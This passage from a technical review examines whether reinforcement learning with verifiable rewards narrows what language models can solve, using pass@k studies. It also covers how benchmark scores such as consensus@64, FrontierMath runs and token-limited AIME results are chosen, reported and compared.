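Zhou tested this on 3,000 problems, sorted by the base model's success rate. On problems in the "boundary" group, the base model succeeded less than 10% of the time but had more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate of at least 0.2%. After GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on this group fell by 39 points on average over three runs. Zhou then had the base model try each problem eight times before training on it. If every attempt failed, a penalty replaced normal training on that problem and kept the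 trained model close to the base model. With this change, pass@256 on the boundary group rose by about two points. Over all problems in a separate test set, pass@256 reached 73.0%, against 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

This is one author's study of one model, and its numbers call for caution. Its scores for the base model and one GRPO run match those published by Yue and colleagues to the decimal, on both benchmarks and at both k = 1 and k = 256. Separate experiments would rarely agree so exactly, especially since Zhou reports 1,000 training steps and Yue and colleagues used 150. The counts of lost problems also conflict, since Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 boundary problems on average but only 201 problems of all kinds. The mechanism is plausible, but these figures add little to the evidence for it until someone else repeats the test.

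*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) proves a related result. It treats a language model as a mixture of strategies, with the same mixture used on every problem. RLVR multiplies the weight of each strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward it earns. Suppose algebra always solves 70 of 100 problems and never the other 30, while geometry does the reverse. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If training shifts the mixture to 90% algebra, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@8 falls to 87%.

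By the theorem, once strategies specialize in this way, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the pass@k curves from before and after the update must cross. The theorem assumes that the model uses the same mixture of strategies on every problem. A model that learned to use algebra on the 70 problems and geometry on the 30 would solve every problem on the first attempt.

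### Does the trained model reason better?

Wen and colleagues accept that base models overtake RL-trained models on pass@k at large k. But they argue that this overstates what base models can solve, because these models often reach correct answers through bad reasoning.

A later study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with a variant of GRPO, on five benchmarks with k up to 1,024. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and even passed it, as in the earlier study. The later study also introduced CoT-Pass@k, which requires a judge model to approve the reasoning as well. On this measure, the trained model stayed well ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and 2025. The gap was wider on the 2025 contest, which took place after the developers had collected Qwen2.5's training data, so the base model could not have memorized the answers.

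The other three benchmarks gave little or no support. On 500 MATH problems and on AMC 2023, the advantage was much smaller, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model already solves these problems in a few tries or remembers them. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, which they attribute to DAPO's training data of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The positive result therefore comes from two contests with thirty problems each, and from a judge that missed inserted errors in an audit. A judge that checks for missing steps may also favor a model that has learned to write its steps out, even if its mathematics is no better.

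Wen and colleagues also give a reason why RLVR should improve reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains reach the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound chains average 0.64 above that and flawed ones 0.16 below, so GRPO makes sound chains more common. The same happens whenever sound chains succeed more often than flawed ones. But this result concerns only averages over the training problems, and a model can write more sound chains overall while losing the rare ones that solved its hardest problems.

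The effect was limited in their own training run. They repeated the DAPO recipe and reached a pass@1 of about 44%, while DAPO's developers had reported more than 50%. After about 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training problems right nearly every time, but the judge still marked the reasoning as flawed in a substantial share of those correct answers.

### The prompt can account for the gain

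Lin, Fang and Yan offer a way to reconcile the two findings in *Steepest Paths First* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for 100 steps in separate runs with two prompts. The "think" prompt lets the model reason at length before answering, while the "no-think" prompt inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go. They tested each version on 250 of the harder MATH problems, with 256 samples per problem, and on 50 problems that the untrained model had failed in 64 no-think samples. For those 50, another model judged the reasoning.

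| Version | Test prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | CoT-Pass@192 on the 50 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no-think | 25.8% | 80.2% | 89.6% | 16% |
| Trained with no-think | no-think | 62.9% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Untrained | think | 61.4% | 90.5% | 92.8% | 50% |
| Trained with no-think | think | 68.6% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 60% |
| Trained with think | think | 63.9% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 52% |

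The first two rows show a gain of 36 points on CoT-Pass@k, which resembles the result from Wen and colleagues. In the third row, the untrained model gets 34 of those points from a change of prompt. When every version uses the think prompt, pass@256 is 0.4 points above or below the untrained model's, a difference of one problem out of 250. The ten-point lead in the fourth row has a 95% interval from 0 to 20 points, so it could be due to chance.

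Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent growth in coverage was the return of a behavior that the no-think prompt had suppressed. Another of their experiments supports this. Using only the untrained model's answers, without checking whether they were correct, they found a direction in its weights along which a small shift has an unusually large effect on the output. Moving the weights once in that direction raised accuracy on held-out problems by almost 14 points and made the answers four times as long. They set the size of the shift by looking at a trained model, so the experiment still depends partly on reinforcement learning.

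In this study, training neither widened nor narrowed coverage when the prompts matched. But the model is very small, the training was short, and the coverage results come from a single run. A model that already solves 93% of the problems also has little room to gain. Qwen2.5-32B has no thinking switch, so the explanation applies to Wen and colleagues' result only by analogy.

Lin and colleagues also showed that rewarding a model for repeating whatever had been its most common answer before training, right or wrong, is enough to make the pass@k curves cross. Pass@1 rose 16.9 points above the untrained model's, because the most common answer is often correct, but pass@32 fell 4.9 points below it. Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised accuracy on problems where the most common answer was wrong but the right one turned up occasionally, without making the wrong answer more frequent.

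### Training that tries to widen coverage

If RLVR loses rare solutions because it seldom samples them, better training might prevent the loss. One proposal is to train for longer and on more kinds of problem. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, argued that earlier studies had covered only one subject and stopped training too early. Lin and colleagues cite it for sustained pass@k gains, but Wen and colleagues say that it found new reasoning patterns and acknowledged a loss on pass@k. Longer training alone is unlikely to prevent the loss, because the 450-step run on Omni-MATH lost coverage faster as it went on.

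AceReason-Nemotron, also from 2025, is a clearer counterexample. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for every k up to 1,024. The lead also persisted on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems where Yue and colleagues had found that the pass@k curves crossed for a different model. Unit tests grade the answers there, so this result doesn't depend on a judge.

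#### Help from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) starts from the groups in which every answer is wrong. In each of three rounds, the method draws 256 samples per training problem to find which problems the model can barely solve and which it can't. A stronger model writes solutions to ten problems of each kind. The weaker model learns from these 20 solutions, and GRPO then continues on problems selected to suit its current level.

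They applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the untrained models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method uses a teacher, it combines reinforcement learning with a little distillation, which was already known to widen coverage. Still, the results show that few worked solutions may be needed to widen it.

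The starting scores are suspiciously low, however. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pass@1 of 9.2% on the MATH problems, although the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 27% on another sample from MATH. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored only 15.2%. Something in the setup, perhaps a short limit on answer length, probably lowered the scores, and part of the gain may come from the models adapting to that setup.

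Hints are another way to get correct answers into a training group. The QuestA method puts the first half of a known solution into the question. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, found that models trained this way come to depend on the hint. Without it, pass@8 on the training problems dropped by 27% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 11% for one with 4 billion. To fix this, they learn a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the effect of a hint and remains when the hint is removed. It raised average pass@8 by 2.6% and 2.2% for the same two models. Results at k = 8 are limited evidence about coverage at k = 256, though.

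#### Training on pass@k itself

Ordinary RLVR maximizes pass@1 on the training problems, so an obvious alternative is to maximize pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, the method of Walder and Karkhanis, does this, and so does *RSPO* (2025). Researchers had previously trained agents for the best of several trials, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) recounts. The change amounts to giving each problem a different weight. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is

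$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 1 this is 1 for every problem. At k = 8 it is 7.5 for a problem with a 1% success rate, 1 at about 26%, and 0.06 at 50%. Training to maximize pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. *RSPO* notes that a model with a 50% success rate already succeeds within ten attempts more than 99.9% of the time, so raising the rate further barely improves pass@10.

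In practice, *RSPO* estimates the weight from the n answers in a training group. If c of them are correct, each correct answer gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

With n = 16 and k = 8, this weight is 1 for a lone correct answer, 0.53 for each of two, 0.12 for each of four and 0.001 for each of eight. Training on pass@k therefore makes better use of rare successes and stops the model from refining what it already does well, but it doesn't help when no answer in the group is correct, because there is nothing to weight.

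The results so far are modest. Walder and Karkhanis report that their method solves more tasks with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, ordinary training was already highly competitive on pass@k at k = 1 and k = 4. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training for pass@k can lower pass@1. The model uses one network for all problems, so an update that helps a hard problem may hurt an easier one, and the pass@k objective gives the hard one more weight.

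Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, change the rewards instead. In their version of GRPO, every wrong answer gets an extra penalty, and correct answers earn less as they become more common in the group. If all eight answers are correct, the model learns nothing from the group. If all eight are wrong, each gets an advantage of −1, so the model still learns from the group, unlike in GRPO. This update only makes the wrong answers less likely, and the method relies on the freed probability going to better ones. Xu and colleagues report consistent pass@k gains on five mathematics benchmarks.

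Another option is to replace this kind of training with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that score well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this gives broader coverage than GRPO.

### Four premises behind the claim

The claim that RLVR narrows what models can solve depends on four premises, and as of the end of 2026, the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

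The claim that pass@k at large k measures what a model can solve is well supported for programming but less secure for mathematics, where people have checked the reasoning behind only a few of the rare successes. The score also depends on the prompt. Changing the prompt raised the untrained Qwen3-0.6B's pass@256 by 3.2 points, more than the drop that Yue and colleagues measured on their training problems. They gave base models no worked examples, which probably lowered those models' scores, so the prompt is unlikely to explain why base models overtook the trained ones at large k.

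Researchers have repeatedly found that the pass@k curves of base and RL-trained models cross, with the base model ahead at large k, in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with standard training. Wen and colleagues reproduced this, and Dragoi and colleagues found base models ahead at large k on one of their test sets. The crossing doesn't always happen. Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms on Omni-MATH, and at k = 256 three of them were level with the base model or slightly above it on the held-out problems. All six were above it on the 500 MATH problems. The GRPO scores in that comparison equal those of the 150-step checkpoint, so the other algorithms may also have stopped before most of the loss. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 in seven combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost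 18 points on MATH, while Qwen3-8B gained 24 on AIME 2025.

**RLVR itself may cause the crossing.** The best evidence is the Omni-MATH run, where coverage fell steadily while the prompt, data and method stayed the same. It shows that this kind of training can reduce coverage, but not that reinforcement learning always does. The loss depends on how long training lasts, which problems it uses, how many answers it samples and how it rewards them. The effect of a penalty for drifting from the base model is unsettled, since it lowered pass@128 for Yue and colleagues but raised pass@256 in a single run by Zhou. AceReason-Nemotron's results suggest that RLVR can raise the whole pass@k curve.

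The weakest premise is that small open models are a good guide to frontier models. None of these studies includes a frontier model, and Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has kept most research to models of at most 32 billion parameters. The standard experiment applies a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on one subject to a base model with no other post-training. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would overtake the base model, and suggested that agents which act, get feedback and try again might learn things that the base model could not do. Testing a frontier model would require the version from before reinforcement learning, hundreds of samples per problem, and problems hard enough that the earlier version doesn't already solve nearly all of them.

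## Which number gets reported, and how far it can be trusted

Developers usually report one percentage per benchmark for a frontier model. This score may be pass@1, or it may come from a system that drew many samples and submitted one of them. Sampling this way can raise the score by ten or twenty points for the same model on the same test.

### Choosing one answer out of many

Majority vote, also called consensus@k or cons@k, draws k samples and submits the most frequent final answer. Best-of-N draws N samples and submits the one that a scoring model ranks highest. Neither needs the answer key, so both can be used on new problems.

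Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is right, so it is an upper bound on the accuracy of any system that submits one of its k samples. The bound applies at equal k, so consensus@64 can't exceed pass@64, but it can easily exceed pass@1. The bound doesn't hold if the system may submit several answers, or if it reads the samples and then writes a new answer.

How close majority voting comes to its ceiling, pass@k, depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, which pass@k doesn't measure. Suppose a problem has a success rate of 30%, so pass@64 is practically 100%. If the other 70% of samples are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each gets about a tenth of the votes, and the correct answer wins more than 95% of the time. If they all give the same wrong answer, the correct one almost never wins, so voting does worse than a single sample, which is right 30% of the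 time.

As k grows, majority-vote accuracy approaches 100% on problems where the correct answer is the model's most common one and 0% on the rest. Best-of-N accuracy depends on the scoring model. A perfect scorer would reach pass@N, while one that ranked answers at random would only match pass@1.

### Three scores for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, reported that o1 got 74% on AIME 2024 with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. o1's pass@1,000 must be at least 93%, because the scoring function can only choose a correct answer if one of the samples contains it.

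An appendix gives the first two measures for three models, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions:

| Model | AIME 2024: one sample | AIME 2024: consensus@64 | GPQA: one sample | GPQA: consensus@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Voting raised o1-preview's GPQA score by five points and o1's by less than one, which put o1-preview slightly ahead of o1. On the biology questions in GPQA, voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%. The text of the same announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, which matches neither figure in the appendix.

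OpenAI also reported how much the choice of submissions mattered in programming. A version of o1 with extra training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions on each of six problems. The system generated many more candidates and picked 50 using the public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while random picks would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. This is close to pass@10,000, and the contest rules would not have allowed that many submissions.

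### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, a mismatch between two measures led to a public dispute. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the company's new reasoning model scored 93.3% at consensus@64 on AIME 2025, an exam released a week earlier. A chart ranked two Grok 3 models above OpenAI's o3-mini (high), and OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out o3-mini's consensus@64 score (Tech Edition, 2025).

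Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures for both measures:

| Model | One sample | Consensus@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not in xAI's chart |

With one sample each, the models rank in the reverse of the order xAI advertised. The two Grok models change places because the smaller one is more accurate on a single attempt but gains less from voting. The o3-mini figure comes from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent competitions and uses pass@1.

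Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that xAI had only copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix disagrees and draws a good distinction. OpenAI had compared o3-mini (high) on one sample with the older o1 (medium) on 64 votes, to show that the new model won even at a disadvantage, whereas xAI gave its own model the advantage. Others in the dispute argued that no such comparison is fair unless it also accounts for how much computing each model used. A 64-vote score takes about 64 times as much computing as a single answer.

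### Counting FrontierMath problems solved at least once

Epoch AI, a research organization, uses repeated runs to estimate how much of its FrontierMath benchmark models could solve. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the main set as 300 research-level problems that can take experts hours or days. A harder set, Tier 4, has 48 problems.

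For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 (medium) 32 times on FrontierMath. Pass@N grew more slowly than the logarithm of N and seemed to level off below 50%. Some earlier evidence had suggested that it grows in proportion to the logarithm, which would eventually take it to 100%. Across these runs and all others that Epoch AI had on file, from all models, 57% of the problems were solved at least once.

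The 57% combines models with different numbers of runs, so it is not pass@k for any model, and obtaining it required an answer key to pick out the successes. GPT-5's apparent limit does not prove that it could not solve the remaining problems, since a problem it solves 9% of the time still has a 5% chance of going unsolved in 32 runs.

On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in a run through the web app and six in another through the programming interface, or 13% each time. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so pass@2 was 17%. It must therefore have solved four problems in both runs, so pass^2 was 8%. Epoch AI calls the combined result pass@2 even though the two runs used different software around the model.

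OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so these runs give no sign that access helped.

Developers and testers have also reported different scores for the same model on the main benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's test than OpenAI had stated, according to Crouse (2025), *OpenAI's o3*. Such differences can come from the number of attempts, the tools, the computing time or the exact set of problems, so a percentage alone isn't enough to resolve them.

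### Where these benchmarks stand now

These cases describe older models, and both benchmarks have since changed. Epoch AI has corrected errors in FrontierMath. On the corrected version, all models score higher and their ranking is similar, according to Digital Applied (2026). Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Part of the rise from 57% may come from the corrections, but a single attempt now scores well above what all models and runs combined had reached a year earlier.

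AIME has become easy, too. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Grok 4 averaged 88% across AIME 2025, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and a mock AIME, against 85% for the previous leaders. Epoch AI took the AIME and HMMT scores from MathArena, not the developers. In a 2026 test by Taşaltı and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 84.5% on AIME 2026 from single samples, about ten points more than o1 scored on the 2024 exam.

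Launch tables in 2026 still mix sources. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) examined xAI's table for Grok 4.6, which compares four models on ten benchmarks. According to a footnote, each rival's score is the best of its self-reported and publicly available results. This rule favors the rivals, which have seven of the ten top scores, but it also means that neighboring figures may come from different testers, prompts and token limits. Some newer agent benchmarks give more information by publishing pass@k and pass^k next to the single-attempt score.

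### Running out of tokens

A token limit is the maximum length of an answer. If a model is still writing when it reaches the limit, the verifier usually finds no final answer and marks the sample wrong, so a tight limit lowers every measure based on the success rate.

The effect can be enormous. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on the English version of AIME 2026. They drew 64 samples per problem, first with a limit of 16,384 tokens and then with 65,536:

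| | Limit of 16,384 tokens | Limit of 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Samples cut off, 4B / 9B | 90% / 84% | 18% / 9% |
| Pass@1, 4B / 9B | 10.5% / 16.2% | 75.4% / 84.5% |
| Pass@64, both models | 40.0% | 96.7% |

The same models appear in both columns. A reader who saw only the left column would conclude that they could solve 12 of the 30 problems, but the right column shows 29.

Allowing longer answers helped more than drawing more samples. Sixty-four samples at the lower limit can use up to 1.05 million tokens per problem, and they included a correct answer for 40% of the problems. One sample at the higher limit uses at most 65,536 tokens, a sixteenth as many, and was correct 75% to 85% of the time. On the other competition sets in the audit, where solutions reached the limit less often, doubling it from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens raised pass@64 by 3 to 17 points.

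It is tempting to leave the unfinished samples out and report accuracy on the rest. Jiang and colleagues explain why this misleads. At a token limit B, each sample is correct, incorrect or unfinished, and

$$P(\text{correct by } B) = P(\text{finished by } B)\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{finished by } B)$$

Samples that finish early tend to be those on easier problems, so the second factor, accuracy among finished samples, is measured on a favorable selection. In the AIME 2026 figures, practically every sample that finished at the lower limit was correct, because the share of correct samples about equals the share that finished. At the higher limit, pass@1 was more than five times as high, but only about 92% of the finished samples were correct.

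Jiang and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with one number-theory problem from MATH and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B. In one attempt, the model reached the correct answer, 97, in 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip when testing 97, rejected it and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, it was still testing candidates when it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, so it is unknown whether it would have been right.

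Their statistical model treats a sample cut off at the token limit the way a medical study treats a patient who is still alive when the study ends. The outcome is unknown, but the time survived is still informative. From the wording of a question and the language model used, the statistical model predicts the chance of each outcome at any limit up to the one used in the experiment. They combine these chances with the beta-binomial method of Kazdan and colleagues to predict pass@k, and can do so for each token limit without refitting the completion model. In this framework, pass@k depends on both the number of attempts and the length of each, but a published curve normally shows only the number of attempts.

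### Thinking mode, prompt and temperature

Many current models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and the effect of this switch depends on the token limit. Taşaltı and colleagues gave the same thirty AIME problems to the two Qwen3.5 models in English, Portuguese and Turkish, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The table averages the two models:

| Language | Thinking | Samples cut off | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
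|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | off | 27.9% | 55.8% | 91.7% |
| English | on | 86.7% | 13.4% | 40.0% |
| Portuguese | off | 2.4% | 54.7% | 95.0% |
| Portuguese | on | 45.8% | 53.2% | 81.7% |
| Turkish | off | 16.6% | 35.7% | 88.3% |
| Turkish | on | 39.9% | 57.2% | 85.0% |

On a single attempt, the models score 20 points higher in English than in Turkish with thinking off, but almost 44 points lower with thinking on. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these differences reflect the mode and the token limit, not ability in a language. The measures also conflict in Turkish, where thinking raised pass@1 by more than 21 points but lowered pass@64 by three.

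Models that offer several levels of reasoning effort show the same sensitivity. Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 model setups on HMMT 2025, including the open model gpt-oss-20b at three effort levels. It came fourth at high effort, third at medium and seventeenth at low.

The prompt can matter as much as training, as the Qwen3-0.6B results showed. Temperature affects the measures differently, because pass@k at large k gains from varied samples. Majority vote also needs some variety, since 64 nearly identical answers at temperature 0 amount to little more than one vote. Taşaltı and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.6 throughout, so changes in temperature did not cause the large swings in their results.

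### Noise on a test of thirty problems

Even with every setting fixed, a single run of a short test is noisy. If a model has a success rate of 0.8 on each of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points, so scores between 66% and 94% would be unremarkable. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging R runs divides these figures by the square root of R, which gives 3.7 points for a single model after four runs and 0.8 after 80.

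This is the worst case for an average of 80%. A model like B, whose success rate on each problem is either 0 or 1, would get the same score on every run. Real models fall between these two cases, and repeated runs are needed to find out where.

The Grok 3 figures show why a score has to be reported with its number of runs. Grok 3 mini trailed o3-mini (high) by 4.6 points on a single attempt. If both scores averaged five runs, that gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but if both averaged 64 runs, it is almost four standard errors.

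Picking the best result adds an upward bias on top of the noise. The higher of two independent runs of the 0.8 model above will exceed its true accuracy by about 4 points on average, and the highest of five by more than 8. A table that lists the best published score for each model will therefore tend to overstate accuracy most for the models that more people have tested.

### A Bayesian alternative

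Hariri and colleagues propose to replace pass@k with an estimate of accuracy that comes with its own uncertainty. They begin by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely on each problem, and then update this with the results. If c_i of n samples on problem i are correct, the updated average for that problem, called the posterior mean, is

$$q_i = \frac{c_i+1}{n+2}$$

The benchmark score is the average of q_i over the T problems, and its variance is

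$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T^2(n+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{T} q_i(1-q_i)$$

They use the variance to compute a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the starting assumption is right. To compare two models, they divide the difference between the scores by its standard deviation. A ratio of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right, and neighboring models with a smaller ratio share a rank.

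They also recommend a stricter rule, which is to declare no winner when the intervals overlap. For two models with equal uncertainty σ, 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9σ apart, while a ratio of 1.645 requires a gap of 2.3σ. The stricter rule is simple to apply, but people who use it will treat some real differences as ties.

With a uniform prior, the new score equals (1 + na)/(n + 2), where a is the average accuracy. This rises whenever a does, so the score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The method therefore contributes the interval but doesn't improve the ranking.

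The score also needs careful interpretation when n is small. If a model answers all 30 problems correctly in each of four runs, its average accuracy is 100%, but its posterior mean is 5/6, or 83%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 88%. The usual standard-error formula errs in the opposite direction and gives an interval of zero width. The Bayesian result is so low because assuming independent uniform success rates on 30 problems implies, before any data, that the average is within about ten points of 50%. With 80 runs the effect nearly disappears, and a model that answers everything correctly has a posterior mean of 98.8%.

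#### How many runs a stable ranking takes

Hariri and colleagues compared eleven models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). They resampled the 80 runs 100,000 times to estimate how many runs were needed before a ranking matched the final order by average accuracy and continued to match it.

| Competition | Average accuracy or posterior mean | Best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 |
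|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 runs | 69.5 runs |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 runs | 48.5 runs |

On the two AIME exams, pass@k often failed to match the reference within 80 runs. On AIME 2025, average accuracy also failed to match it. When 20 models were ranked instead of 11, the order did not stabilize within 80 runs on any competition.

Much of this is due to pairs of models with similar accuracy. In a simulation with 30 problems and true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs per model put the better one first only 84% of the time, and it took 199 runs to reach about 95%. That is almost 12,000 answers to detect a 1.3-point difference that most users would have no reason to care about.

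More runs also can't make a ranking hold on other tests. Among the 20 setups, gpt-oss-20b at high effort ranked third to fifth on three of the competitions but eleventh on BrUMO.

#### What the comparison with pass@k leaves open

The reference ranking is as much a problem for judging pass@k as for judging pass^k, because a measure of coverage can also correctly disagree with average accuracy. Even with more runs, pass@20 would still rank Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra differently from pass@1, and a test like this one would count the disagreement as a failure of pass@20.

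All the measures eventually agreed in the simulation by Hariri and colleagues, but that was because of the success rates they chose for their simulated models, and it won't always happen. A fairer test would compare each measure's ranking of the models after n runs with the same measure's ranking after all 80, for example pass@8 with pass@8. This would show how noisy each measure is, separately from whether it measures accuracy.

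Pass@k would probably still do worse on some tests, because it is very noisy when k is close to n. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no formula for its uncertainty, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived exact formulas.

Regardless of this argument, the Bayesian method's support for more than two outcomes per sample deserves wider use. Each outcome has its own weight, so an evaluator could record "unfinished" separately from "wrong". The method can also use results from an older version of a model as the starting assumption for a new one. In simulations this helped when the new model had few runs, but too much old data made the ranking worse. A developer who used this option in a launch table would be mixing the old model's score into the new one's.

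### What to publish beside a score

A reader can interpret a score, and compare it with another, if the developer or tester states the following:

- the measure and its k, along with the threshold τ for G-Pass@k or Cover@τ
- the selection rule, if a system submitted one of several samples, and what information it used to choose
- n, the number of samples per problem, and the estimator
- the token limit and the share of samples that reached it
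- the temperature, top-p, prompt and thinking mode or effort level
- an interval, with a note on whether it covers only the randomness of sampling or also the choice of problems

The result for Qwen3.5-9B can serve as an example of how to report these scores. On the 30 English problems of AIME 2026, the model reached a pass@1 of 84.5% and a pass@64 of 96.7%, computed from 64 samples per problem with the unbiased estimator and no selection. It ran in thinking mode at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 65,536 tokens that cut off about 9% of samples. The sampling error of pass@1 is at most ±1.6 points at 95% confidence. The pass@64 score means that the model solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once.

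The most useful addition would be the number of correct samples on each problem, which for this entry means 30 whole numbers. Every measure except majority vote could be calculated from them. Majority vote also depends on how often wrong answers repeat, so the evaluator would have to publish how often each final answer occurred.
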